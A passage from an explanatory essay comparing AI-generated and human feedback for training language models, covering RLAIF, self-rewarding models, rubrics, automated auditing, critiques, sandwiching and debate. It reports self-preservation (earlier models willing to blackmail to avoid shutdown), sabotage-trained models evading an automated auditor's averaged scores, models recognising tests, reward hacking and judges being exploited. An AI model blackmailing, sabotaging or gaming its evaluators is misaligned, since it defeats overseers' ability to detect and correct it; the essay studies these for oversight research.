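Paid workers judged the resulting models about as helpful as models trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harm, but less harmful. However, the comparison favoured the new method, because the models trained on human labels were judged by a different standard from the one they had been trained on. Their harm labels came from an earlier project, whose workers had often rewarded bare refusals. For the new test, the researchers told workers to prefer answers that explained their objections.

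Supporters could argue that human labels have to be collected again when the standard changes, whereas a developer with an AI judge can edit a sentence and relabel everything. Bai and colleagues did something like this when overtrained models became preachy and told users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". They rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve, though they report no measurement of this. People can also inspect a short list of principles, while nobody can work out what tens of thousands of labels reward as a whole by reading them.

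Under the older method, workers got a model to produce harmful text and then compared the results. Under the newer one, no one had to label the 182,831 pairs. People still wrote 42,496 of the prompts and compared another 8,135 pairs for harm in the final tests, so the method reduced their exposure to harmful text but did not end it.

### One comparison, from prompt to reward

Bai and colleagues mixed the two kinds of label, so their experiment could not show whether AI labels alone do as well as human ones. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google made that comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024). They took existing sets of human comparisons, had a language model label the same pairs, and trained one reward model on each set of labels. The labeller was the large version of PaLM 2, Google's main model in 2023, and the model being trained was the smallest version.

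Suppose a Reddit post about a quarrel between flatmates over rent has two summaries, A and B. The researchers give the labeller instructions, the post and both summaries, and ask it to explain which summary is better, considering coherence, accuracy and coverage. They then add its explanation to the prompt, ask for a verdict of "1" or "2", and look only at the probabilities of those two tokens.

Suppose the log-probabilities are −0.50 for "1" and −1.35 for "2". The probabilities are then 0.61 and 0.26, with the rest spread over other tokens. Rescaled to sum to one, these become 70% for A and 30% for B. Language models tend to favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers ask again with the summaries swapped. If A now gets 56%, the label is the average of the two runs, 63% for A and 37% for B.

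A human label usually records only that A won. The AI label also records how close the contest was, and the reward model's loss takes this into account:

loss = −0.63 · log P − 0.37 · log(1 − P)

where P is the reward model's own probability that A is better. If it currently scores A at 2 and B at 1, then P is 73% and the loss is 0.68. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.66 when P is 63%, which requires a gap of 0.53 between the scores. Training therefore narrows the gap, whereas a plain verdict for A would have widened it.

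Next, the model in training writes a new summary of a post, and the reward model gives it a score of, say, 1.4. Lee and colleagues multiply the score by 0.95 and subtract 0.05 times a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the summary is now 100 times as likely as it was at the start, the penalty is the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6, and the result is 0.95 × 1.4 − 0.05 × 4.6 = 1.10. Another network estimates how well the model usually does on that post. If its estimate is 0.80, the summary did 0.30 better than expected, so training makes it more likely.

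This procedure has a weakness. The reward model learns from answers by the starting model, and its scores become less reliable as the trained model's answers change. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried a direct variant with no reward model, in which a language model rates every new answer from 1 to 10 during training. The reward is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities:

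s = 1 · P(1) + 2 · P(2) + … + 10 · P(10)

If the judge gives 10% to a rating of 6, 30% to 7, 40% to 8 and 20% to 9, then s is 7.7. The researchers rescale this to a range from −1 to 1, where it becomes 0.49 if the scaling is linear.

### How AI labels compared with human labels

Human evaluators ranked answers from the models without knowing a correct answer in advance. The baseline is the model before any training on preferences.

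| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, adjusted for length | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels preferred to baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% |
| Human labels preferred to baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% |
| AI labels preferred to human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% |
| AI labels from the smallest PaLM 2, preferred to baseline | 68% | 59% | not tested |
| Direct variant with the smallest PaLM 2, preferred to baseline | 74% | 65% | 66% |

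The small differences between human and AI labels in the first two rows are not statistically significant. Both kinds of training produced summaries averaging over 160 characters, compared with 132 for the baseline, and people may favour longer summaries. When Lee and colleagues estimated the results for summaries of equal length, both win rates fell by about 12 points, so they remained level.

The third task was to respond harmlessly in conversation. In many pairs, both answers were equally safe, so the evaluators rated each answer separately. They judged 88% of answers harmless from the model trained with AI labels, 76% from the one trained with human labels and 64% from the baseline. On this task, the advantage over human labels was statistically significant.

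The results with a small judge suggest that a model can improve without feedback from a larger one. When the judge was the same size as the trained model, people preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 71% with a larger judge. In the direct variant for helpful dialogue, the starting model was also the judge, and it improved by training on its own ratings.

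AI labels also improved as the labelling model got larger. On pairs of summaries, the smallest PaLM 2 agreed with the human label 62.7% of the time, the next size up 73.8% and the large version 78.0%. People agreed with one another on 73–77% of such pairs. The comparison slightly favours the model, because its test included only pairs on which the human labeller had been confident. These models are now long out of date, and a supporter of AI feedback would expect current judges to do at least as well.

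Lee and colleagues also found that predicting human preferences better did not lead to a better model. For summaries, the reward model trained on human labels predicted new human choices 79.3% of the time, compared with 74.2% for the one trained on AI labels, yet people liked the resulting summaries equally well. Combining AI and human labels worked no better than using human labels alone. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones, so they could argue for using AI labels without showing an improvement in quality.

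But people can judge all of these tasks. A reader can check a short summary against a Reddit post in about a minute, and most people can tell whether a reply is rude or dangerous. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for the argument from volume, but not for the argument from difficulty. Lee and colleagues recommend keeping carefully trained human experts as the standard in fields such as medicine, law and employment.

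### Models that judge their own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a single model both write answers and judge them, so that its judging would improve along with its writing. They started with the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 and trained it on 3,200 example answers written by people and 1,630 example evaluations. The model wrote the evaluations itself, and the researchers kept those that ranked answers in the same order as people had.

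In each round, a separate, fixed model writes new prompts, and the model in training gives four answers to each. It then scores each of its own answers out of five, adding a point for each of five conditions the answer meets, such as being relevant or showing expert knowledge. It scores each answer three times, and the researchers average the scores. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt form a labelled pair, and the model trains on these pairs with direct preference optimisation. The improved model then writes and judges the answers for the next round.

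The first round used 3,964 such pairs. GPT-4, as evaluator, preferred the new model on 55.5% of test prompts and the old one on 11.7%, with ties on the rest. After another 6,942 pairs, the next model beat its predecessor by 47.7% to 12.5%. The model's rankings also came to agree more closely with human rankings, so each round began with better labels than the last. Yuan and colleagues argue that this could lift the limit that human ability places on training, though they expect the gains to level off.

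Yuan and colleagues found little or no improvement in mathematics and logical reasoning, and conclude that the method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also describes earlier self-rewarding methods as poor at mathematics, so it has the model judge individual steps of a solution instead of whole answers.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) suggests why by analysing a simplified version of the loop, in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model already gives it. If training matches that reward exactly, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. A model that starts out 60% in favour of one answer and 40% in favour of another moves to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. This makes the model more reliable only if its first choice was right. With the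 five-point prompt that Yuan and colleagues used, the model's scores can differ from its initial preferences, since it can criticise an answer that it was likely to give, but the loop still doesn't supply any facts that the model lacks.

### Rubrics as rewards

A score out of ten depends on whatever the judge happens to notice. Rubrics break it into smaller questions that are easier to answer consistently. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used a separate rubric for every prompt, with 7 to 20 criteria and a weight for each. The AI judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion (c = 1) or not (c = 0), and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

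r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, criteria about avoiding common errors 0.9, important criteria 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Suppose a question about sudden chest pain has one criterion of each kind. An answer tells the person to seek emergency care (essential), uses plain language (optional) and avoids recommending unproven remedies (an error to avoid), but doesn't ask about current medication (important). Its reward is (1.0 + 0.3 + 0.9) / 2.9, or 0.76. An answer that met every criterion except the one about emergency care would get 0.66. A developer who thinks this gap is too small can see which weight to change, which is impossible with a single overall score.

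Gunjal and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on questions from medicine and science, and tested it on medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. In one set of runs they compared several sources of reward:

| Source of the reward | Score on medical conversations |
|---|---|
| AI judge gives one overall rating | 23.9% |
| AI judge compares the answer with a reference answer | 31.7% |
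| AI judge uses a rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| AI judge uses a rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| AI judge uses a rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

In all three rubric conditions, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating. This worked better than the weighted sum, which the researchers found easier to inspect but brittle. Using one list of general criteria for every prompt did worse than writing a rubric for each question.

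The same model supplied the rewards and graded the medical test, so training may partly have fitted what that grader scores highly. A separate test of difficult multiple-choice science questions avoids this problem because the answers are known. On that test, the model trained with rubrics did up to 7% better, in relative terms, than the one trained on overall ratings.

By 2026 researchers were also using rubrics alongside automatic checks. A check on the final answer gives full marks to a model that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that penalises such reasoning in mathematics, and other work in which combining automatic checks with rubrics did better than using either alone. The survey also covers rubrics for tasks with no automatic check, where they matter most to the argument for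 AI feedback.

### Automated auditing

Labelling answers one at a time can miss faults that show up only over a long conversation, as the sycophantic version of GPT-4o showed. Reading enough conversations to find such faults is slow, and developers now give much of this work to models. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source tool in which an auditor model probes a target model and a third model scores the transcript.

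A person starts an audit by writing a short instruction. In one example, the auditor poses as a partner in a wealth-management firm who wants investment advice, and plants a file revealing that the firm will soon alter the AI adviser to push risky investments on every client. The auditor invents the client records, simulates the target's tools, and talks to the target over many turns. If an approach fails, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another. The judge then collects quotations from the transcript and scores it on 36 qualities, such as whether the target deceived the user. Collecting the quotations first made the judge less likely to invent details.

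Anthropic tried the tool on 14 models with 111 instructions. Five models took turns as auditor and judge, which gave 555 transcripts and 2,775 scores for each model tested. The transcripts often ran to tens of thousands of tokens. If each were 20,000 tokens long, about an hour's reading, one person would need almost four years of full-time work to read them all once. The scores depend heavily on the choice of scenarios, so they are useful for comparing models but mean little on their own.

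Leike, who is now at Anthropic, calls this method "very imperfect" but "the best alignment metric we have to date" in *Alignment is not solved*, a post written after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved markedly over six months of 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's also improved. A model may recognise a test and behave better than usual, which would inflate its score. Leike thinks this effect is minor, at least for Anthropic's models. He reports that Anthropic removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 more prone to recognise tests, and that the final model recognised fewer tests and also misbehaved less.

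### What Anthropic discloses

Anthropic also uses models to make training data that addresses the problems its audits find. In tests, earlier models had been willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. To stop this kind of harmful behaviour in models acting on their own, the company made example answers, prompts for reinforcement learning and synthetic data for its reward models. Leike writes that such behaviour fell to almost nothing with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and has stayed there.

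*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) discloses that existing Claude models generate training data for later ones, monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and help assess whether newly trained models are aligned. According to Leike, Claude also does most of the transcript reading. Anthropic has used the tool Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that no AI company controls the tool.

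These accounts show that AI feedback has become routine at one large developer, which may not be typical. Leike does not say what share of Anthropic's preference labels still comes from people. He also admits that the company spent much of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks without much progress, and that its current methods depend on people being able to read and understand model outputs. So even an optimist with access to a leading company's results claims success mainly on tasks that people can still judge.

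### The work left to people

Cao and colleagues define automated alignment as using as little human intervention as possible, but they expect human oversight to remain crucial. People will have less work to do, but it will take more skill. Someone has to write the principles, and Bai and colleagues admit that they chose theirs in a fairly ad hoc way for research. They think a wider group of people should write the principles for real products. Models can draft rubrics, but Gunjal and colleagues found that the drafts were better when the model had a good reference answer to work from. For new kinds of question, an expert may have to provide that answer.

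People also choose what the model trains on and what the auditors look for. Anthropic found that models were good at varying a scenario but weak at inventing one, so specific human instructions gave the best audits. Meridian Labs now supplies more than 170 ready-made scenarios, which saves work but means many users will look for the same faults.

Finally, people check the judges. Anthropic advises users of Petri to read a small set of transcripts and adjust the judge until its scores make sense, before running it on thousands. Treutlein and colleagues tested how much this reading matters by mixing three models trained to sabotage the company's work with two normal ones. The automated auditor's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three. A researcher who read some of the highest-scoring transcripts identified the other two within the two hours allowed. The AI judge had scored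 nearly all the individual transcripts correctly, but the evidence was lost when the system averaged and summarised thousands of them.

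## The case for keeping human judges and giving them AI help

Supporters of assisted evaluation, often called scalable oversight, want AI to do the reading, searching and fault-finding while people make the final judgement, much as Treutlein and colleagues divided the work in their sabotage test. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) describes the aim as using machines for all the thinking that evaluation requires, so that people can concentrate on expressing their preferences.

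Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in the Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity*, argue for keeping people involved even if AI judges become more accurate, because human preferences partly define what a good output is. Those preferences change, and a model is unlikely to work out what people want in an entirely new situation without asking them. An AI judge might also deliberately distort its ratings, and institutions have much more experience guarding against untrustworthy people than against untrustworthy models. Jain and colleagues add that people and AI judges have different weaknesses, so a team may be harder for a model in training to exploit than either one alone.

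### Why checking can be easier than producing

The approach depends on work being easier to evaluate than to produce. Leike points out that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and that buyers can choose a smartphone without knowing how to build one. He thinks the same is true of academic research, including alignment research.

Finding bugs in software is a good example. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a request for a program that opens files only if they are in a folder called /safedir. ChatGPT's solution checked whether the file's full path started with that name. A reviewer could easily miss the flaw, but a critic model commented that someone could get around the check by giving another folder a similar name. A reviewer with some knowledge of file paths, but no talent for finding security holes, can then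 confirm the flaw in a minute, because the path /safedir-old/passwords also starts with /safedir.

The premise fails for economic policy. A model can draft a tax reform in seconds, but the reform's effects take years to appear and are hard to separate from other changes in the economy. Leike himself doubts that anyone has a good system for working out which policies are good. A critic model could generate the objection that the reform will discourage investment, but checking that objection would be about as hard as judging the reform.

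Even for software, the premise is weaker than it looks, because confirming a bug that someone has pointed out is easy, but confirming that no bugs remain is much harder. A person who relies on an assistant to list a program's faults will approve the program if the assistant misses the worst one. Leike accepts this when he says people could judge a whole code base if their assistant were perfect at finding its bugs.

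### Splitting a hard judgement into easier ones

Decomposition means dividing a task into parts that people can judge separately. Wu and colleagues used it in 2021 to train a model to summarise books. A judge would normally have to read the whole book to know whether a summary was accurate. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) calls this work an early success on a realistic task.

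Suppose a novel has 100,000 words. The model divides it into 50 passages of 2,000 words and summarises each in 200 words. It then condenses these summaries in groups of ten, using 200 words for each group, which leaves five summaries totalling 1,000 words. Finally, it condenses those five into one 200-word summary. Someone judging the summary of a passage reads 2,200 words, and someone judging the final summary reads 1,200. Human judgements at every stage become training data, although none of the judges has read the novel.

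The method can fail even if every judge is right. In a detective novel, a sensible summary of chapter two might leave out the gardener's muddy boots. If the boots turn out to be the key evidence, the final summary cannot explain the ending, and the person judging it cannot tell what is missing.

Recursive reward modelling extends the idea from parts of one task to a series of increasingly difficult tasks. Leike explains it in levels:

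- At level one, people can judge the outputs unaided. Developers use ordinary RLHF to train a model on such tasks, for example pointing out a bug in a program.
- At level two, people can no longer judge reliably alone, but they can with the help of a level-one assistant. They might judge a whole code base after the assistant has listed its bugs.
- At level three, people need a level-two assistant, whose own training already depended on assisted judgements. Proving that a bug exists might take a complicated test program, for example, and people may need another assistant to find the faults in that.

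Each level depends on the assistants below it. Leike admitted that it is hard to know when to trust an assistant whose work people cannot check directly, and hard to know which level a task belongs to. A model might learn to detect tasks that are too difficult for its supervisors at their current level, and behave without constraint on them. He had no solution to this, but argued that level two alone would be very useful.

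Xu and colleagues tested a simple form of decomposition with people hired online. They took 191 questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had little confidence and had the model split each one into subtasks. People answered the subtasks on which the model was unsure, and the model combined all the answers. Compared with people working alone, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long passages, 18 points on very difficult academic questions and 10 points on questions that required a search for facts. It did not rise on three sets of questions about detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model divided up the content of the conversation instead of the question of whether a speaker was being deceptive. Each figure comes from about 30 questions or fewer, so the sizes of the gains are uncertain. The contrast still makes sense, because people can check separate facts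 one at a time, while deception may only show in how the parts of a conversation fit together.

### Critiques

A model can also help by criticising an output and leaving the person to decide whether each criticism is right. To test this, researchers need outputs with flaws that they know about but the judges do not. Leike recommends adding a subtle mistake to a real answer and comparing how often people find it with and without the model's help.

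In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI gave people AI help in finding faults in summaries of stories and articles. A model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the rest, sometimes hiding a flaw on purpose. Labellers had to list as many faults as they could. Half of them also saw up to eight criticisms written by a model, which they could accept, edit or ignore. Labellers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with this help and 27% of the time without it. They also found fault with 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without help.

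The extra criticisms were about as reliable as the rest. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged 71% of the criticisms valid when they came from labellers with help, and 73% when they came from labellers without it. But labellers with help still missed more than half of the planted flaws. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that their models could recognise a poor summary without being able to describe what was wrong with it, and larger models did not clearly close this gap. An assistant like this may therefore fail to tell its user about a flaw that the assistant can detect.

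Two years later, McAleese and colleagues applied the method to code when they built CriticGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described them. They then ranked several critiques of each program, and the researchers used the rankings to train a GPT-4 model with RLHF to write better critiques. Because the contractors knew about at least one real bug, they could tell whether a critique had found something important.

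CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors reviewing the code themselves. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code where ChatGPT had made the bugs itself, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to the human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in training data that human labellers had rated "flawless".

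One objection is that assistants can mislead the people they help. CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, and its longer critiques contained both more real bugs and more invented ones. A person who accepts an invented bug will give a good answer too low a rating. Training a critic on human approval could make this worse, because the critic might become more convincing instead of more accurate, as the models of Wen and colleagues did.

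McAleese and colleagues reply that people can filter the critic's comments. In their human-AI teams, contractors started from a critique that CriticGPT had written. They often deleted comments, and less often added their own. These teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones. The contractors helped by removing false alarms, but they found few bugs that the model had missed, so their role was narrower than the one in the original argument for human judges.

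### Non-experts with an assistant

Planted flaws test whether people notice a particular mistake. Sandwiching, which Cotra proposed in 2021, tests more broadly whether people with AI help can reach the right answers in a subject they don't know. The researcher picks a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people then use the model to do the task as well as they can without consulting an expert, and the researcher compares their answers with the experts'. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a model more capable than any person, except that experts can check their work.

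Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version at Anthropic, described in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from academic and professional exams, or questions about a story of about 5,000 words that they had five minutes to read. They could chat freely with a model that often made mistakes. The researchers checked participants' answers against known answers instead of using experts.

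| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

Participants found sensible ways to question the model. They asked about each option separately, restarting the conversation in between to check whether the answers were consistent. In the reading task, they asked for quotations and looked them up in the story. Still, when the group was most confident in an answer, it was wrong 19% of the time on exam questions and 12% of the time on reading.

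The study was small, with five participants for each task. Bowman and colleagues left out the best participant in each group because both did better alone than the model did. They also told participants the right answer after every question, which nobody could do in the situation the experiment is meant to represent.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found a less encouraging explanation for part of the result. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. A person and a model can do better together than either does alone in this way, without anyone judging the model's arguments, but only as long as people know things that the model does not. The evidence for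 this explanation is indirect, since participants may also have exchanged more messages about harder questions.

Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 192 people, who answered questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Few participants could know the answers already. Each had four questions, three of which GPT-3.5 had answered correctly when asked directly. Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting its original answers. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made no significant difference overall, but it helped when the model's answer was wrong.

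The pattern is common outside alignment research. In a review cited by Recchia and colleagues, Vaccaro and colleagues found that across 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were better at the task than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. Assisted evaluation is meant for tasks on which the AI is better, so the second result is a serious problem for its supporters.

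### When people trust the help too much

These results are disappointing partly because people over-rely on AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) collects evidence of the shortcuts they take. Users treat fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced developers assume that a coding agent will do what its plan describes, and that code is correct if it passes its unit tests. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues had people research a model's answers online, and the participants became more confident in the answers even when these were wrong.

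Supporters reply that the design of the help can reduce over-reliance. Jain and colleagues tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. People had to mark each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of human raters was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Letting people decide those sentences and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

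The researchers then gave different groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output for the uncertain sentences. Raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. For raters who saw only its search results and selected quotations, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and did not fall when it was wrong. When several of these raters voted on each uncertain sentence, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. This is one of the clearest demonstrations that people and AI can do better together than either does alone, even when the AI is the better judge overall.

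In a later round, the pool of raters had more practice, and unaided individual accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Handing the uncertain sentences to people was still useful. The study suggests that a developer would have to keep testing whether its form of assistance helps as its raters improve.

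Xu and colleagues tried both ideas on a wider range of tasks and found much smaller gains. Having people answer the questions GPT-5-mini was unsure about raised overall accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence did not reliably predict which ones. On the questions where the model was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Most of that gain came from people adopting the model's correct suggestions, and they did not get significantly better at catching its mistakes.

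*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports more favourable results in legal work. It tested an AI assistant for reviewing requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when the person being sued doesn't respond. Reviewers had to check whether each case met a set of legal requirements. The assistant made them more accurate and efficient. They sometimes relied on it too much, but still caught most of its mistakes. The task fits the premise that checking an answer is easier than producing one, because each requirement is fairly specific and the evidence is in the file.

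### Debate

An assistant that argues for one answer may leave out the evidence against it. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models defend opposing answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. Rewarding the winner during training encourages each model to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge only has to recognise those mistakes rather than find them.

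In theory, a judge can settle a dispute about a very long argument by checking a small part of it. Suppose a model defends its answer with an argument of 1,024 steps, one of which is false. Its opponent says which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds, a single step remains. The judge checks only that step, so a person who could never follow the whole argument can still reach the right verdict.

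Debate works only under strong assumptions. The honest debater must be able to find the error, the argument must divide into steps that can be judged separately, and the judge must be reliable on the final step. More generally, lying convincingly has to be harder than exposing a lie. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues as showing that dishonest debaters could win if judges make systematic errors. So debate may fail on a hard-to-supervise task if the judge is mistaken about the step in dispute.

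A dishonest debater can also hide an error in an argument too long to check. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false, perhaps because it contradicts a known fact, without knowing which step is wrong. If it has to guess which half contains the error in each of ten rounds, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false step. Otherwise, the judge examines a correct step and may conclude that the whole argument is sound.

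In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a form of debate in which one model breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. The second model can then express doubt about an argument without identifying the exact error. This answers the objection in theory, but it requires a model that can estimate those probabilities well.

Early experiments gave mixed results. According to Carro and colleagues, Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not help people answer questions about long stories. Debate did better when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. In that setting, Khan and colleagues showed in 2024 that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Recchia and colleagues report that stronger models had the opposite effect in the same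 study when judges heard from a single adviser, who argued for a wrong answer half the time. Judges agreed more often with a stronger adviser, so their accuracy fell. Kenton and colleagues tested weak AI judges on many tasks in 2024 and found that, where the debaters had no hidden text, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer directly.

Carro and colleagues tested debate with human judges, without giving the debaters a hidden text. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser who was equally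 likely to defend either statement, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the judges started below the 50% expected from guessing. With only about 90 judges in this condition, their 57.6% accuracy after debate is not clearly better than guessing. Combining several judges' votes and giving more weight to confident ones raised accuracy to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy.

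AI judges gained less consistently. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger AI judges already knew most of the answers, so they had less to gain than people did. This also weakens the case for human judges, because GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time before it read any debate, while people were right 58% of the time after reading one. A supporter can reply that debate is meant for questions where nobody knows whether to trust the model, but nobody can measure whether debate works on those questions.

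In another test, on claims about COVID-19 and the climate, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that a single adviser helped AI judges more than debate did when the adviser was right, but sharply reduced their accuracy when the adviser was wrong. Accuracy was steadier with debate. For feedback used in training, steady accuracy may matter more than high average accuracy, because a model that can win approval for a wrong answer will learn to do so.

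Only a few studies have trained models with debate. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Wells and colleagues used a weaker AI judge to reward debaters. The debaters got better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge. Also in 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary AI feedback. Neither study shows that a human judge would do better than an AI one.

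The gap in ability between judge and debaters may also limit debate. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Engels and colleagues compared ways of supervising a stronger model in four games. At a given gap in ability, debate succeeded more often than the other methods, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised model became stronger.

### How much human labour it saves

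Most forms of assistance improve judgements but don't make them much quicker. Labellers in the experiment by Saunders and colleagues took slightly longer with help because they had more faults to write down. People in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues spent about seven minutes on each question and did worse than if they had accepted the model's answer.

Decomposition can save a great deal of reading. In the novel example, someone judging the final summary reads 1,200 words instead of more than 100,000. The summaries of individual passages also need judging, but people can judge a sample while a reward model scores the rest.

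The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how much rating time AI help saves. They collected about 5.5 ratings per sentence, and unaided raters completed about 25 ratings an hour, so rating all 1,918 sentences would take about 420 hours. Raters who saw the AI's evidence worked on harder sentences and completed about 15 ratings an hour. At that speed, rating only the 280 uncertain sentences would take about 100 hours, which cuts the work by about three quarters and gives more accurate results. The saving comes from accepting the AI's verdict unchecked on the other 1,638 sentences, not from people judging faster.

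## The case against relying on automated feedback

Critics of automated feedback give two reasons for not accepting an AI's verdicts unchecked. On tasks that people judge well, developers want to measure human preference itself, so an AI label is only an estimate of it. Jain and colleagues make this argument, as do researchers who study privacy. On tasks that people judge badly, Bowkis and colleagues object that there are no trusted human labels to show that an AI judge is right. The two arguments are compatible because they concern different tasks, even though the first treats people as the authority and the second treats them as unreliable.

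### When human preference is the target

A charity worker asks an AI agent to email a foundation for a $12,500 grant, using budget figures from the charity's banking software. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a suitable email but included the charity's bank balance. This was a mistake because the funder didn't need the balance, though the charity's accountant would expect to see it. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses cases like this to argue that human judgement partly defines what a privacy violation is. Even an AI judge that reasons flawlessly will therefore misjudge privacy if it is wrong about what people expect.

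Tamber and colleagues had models generate 1,350 such scenarios, each with two possible actions by an agent. They paid 599 people to mark whether each action leaked sensitive information, whether it omitted something the task needed, and which action they preferred. The annotators explained their choices in writing. Pairs of annotators agreed about leaks 78.4% of the time and about omissions 75.8% of the time.

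These two figures look alike but mean different things, because annotators marked omissions in only 16.5% of responses. Two people who marked 16.5% of responses at random would agree 72.4% of the time, mostly by both marking nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was only 0.12 for omissions, compared with 0.56 for leaks.

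The researchers then asked four AI judges from Google and OpenAI to label new responses to the same scenarios. Without human annotations, the judges' average agreement with one another on leaks was 0.47. It rose to 0.71 when they could read what people had written about the two original responses. Part of this rise may come from giving all the judges the same notes. In a stricter test, the researchers compared the judges' labels with their own careful labels for 30 scenarios. Average agreement rose from 0.45 to 0.54 when the judges saw annotations of the other response in the pair, while the majority verdict of the paid annotators scored 0.62. However, GPT-5.5 scored 0.59 without annotations, so the best AI judge was almost as good as the paid annotators on this small sample.

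The annotations mattered more in training. For each scenario, a judge read the two original responses along with people's labels and reasons, then compared new responses from the model being trained. The judge was a frozen copy of that model, so the improvement could not have come from a stronger model. The table shows the share of responses that neither leaked nor omitted anything important.

| Model | Before training | Reward for matching lists of words | Reward model trained on human labels | Judge that reads the human annotations |
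|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.9% | 24.1% | 25.8% | 27.3% |
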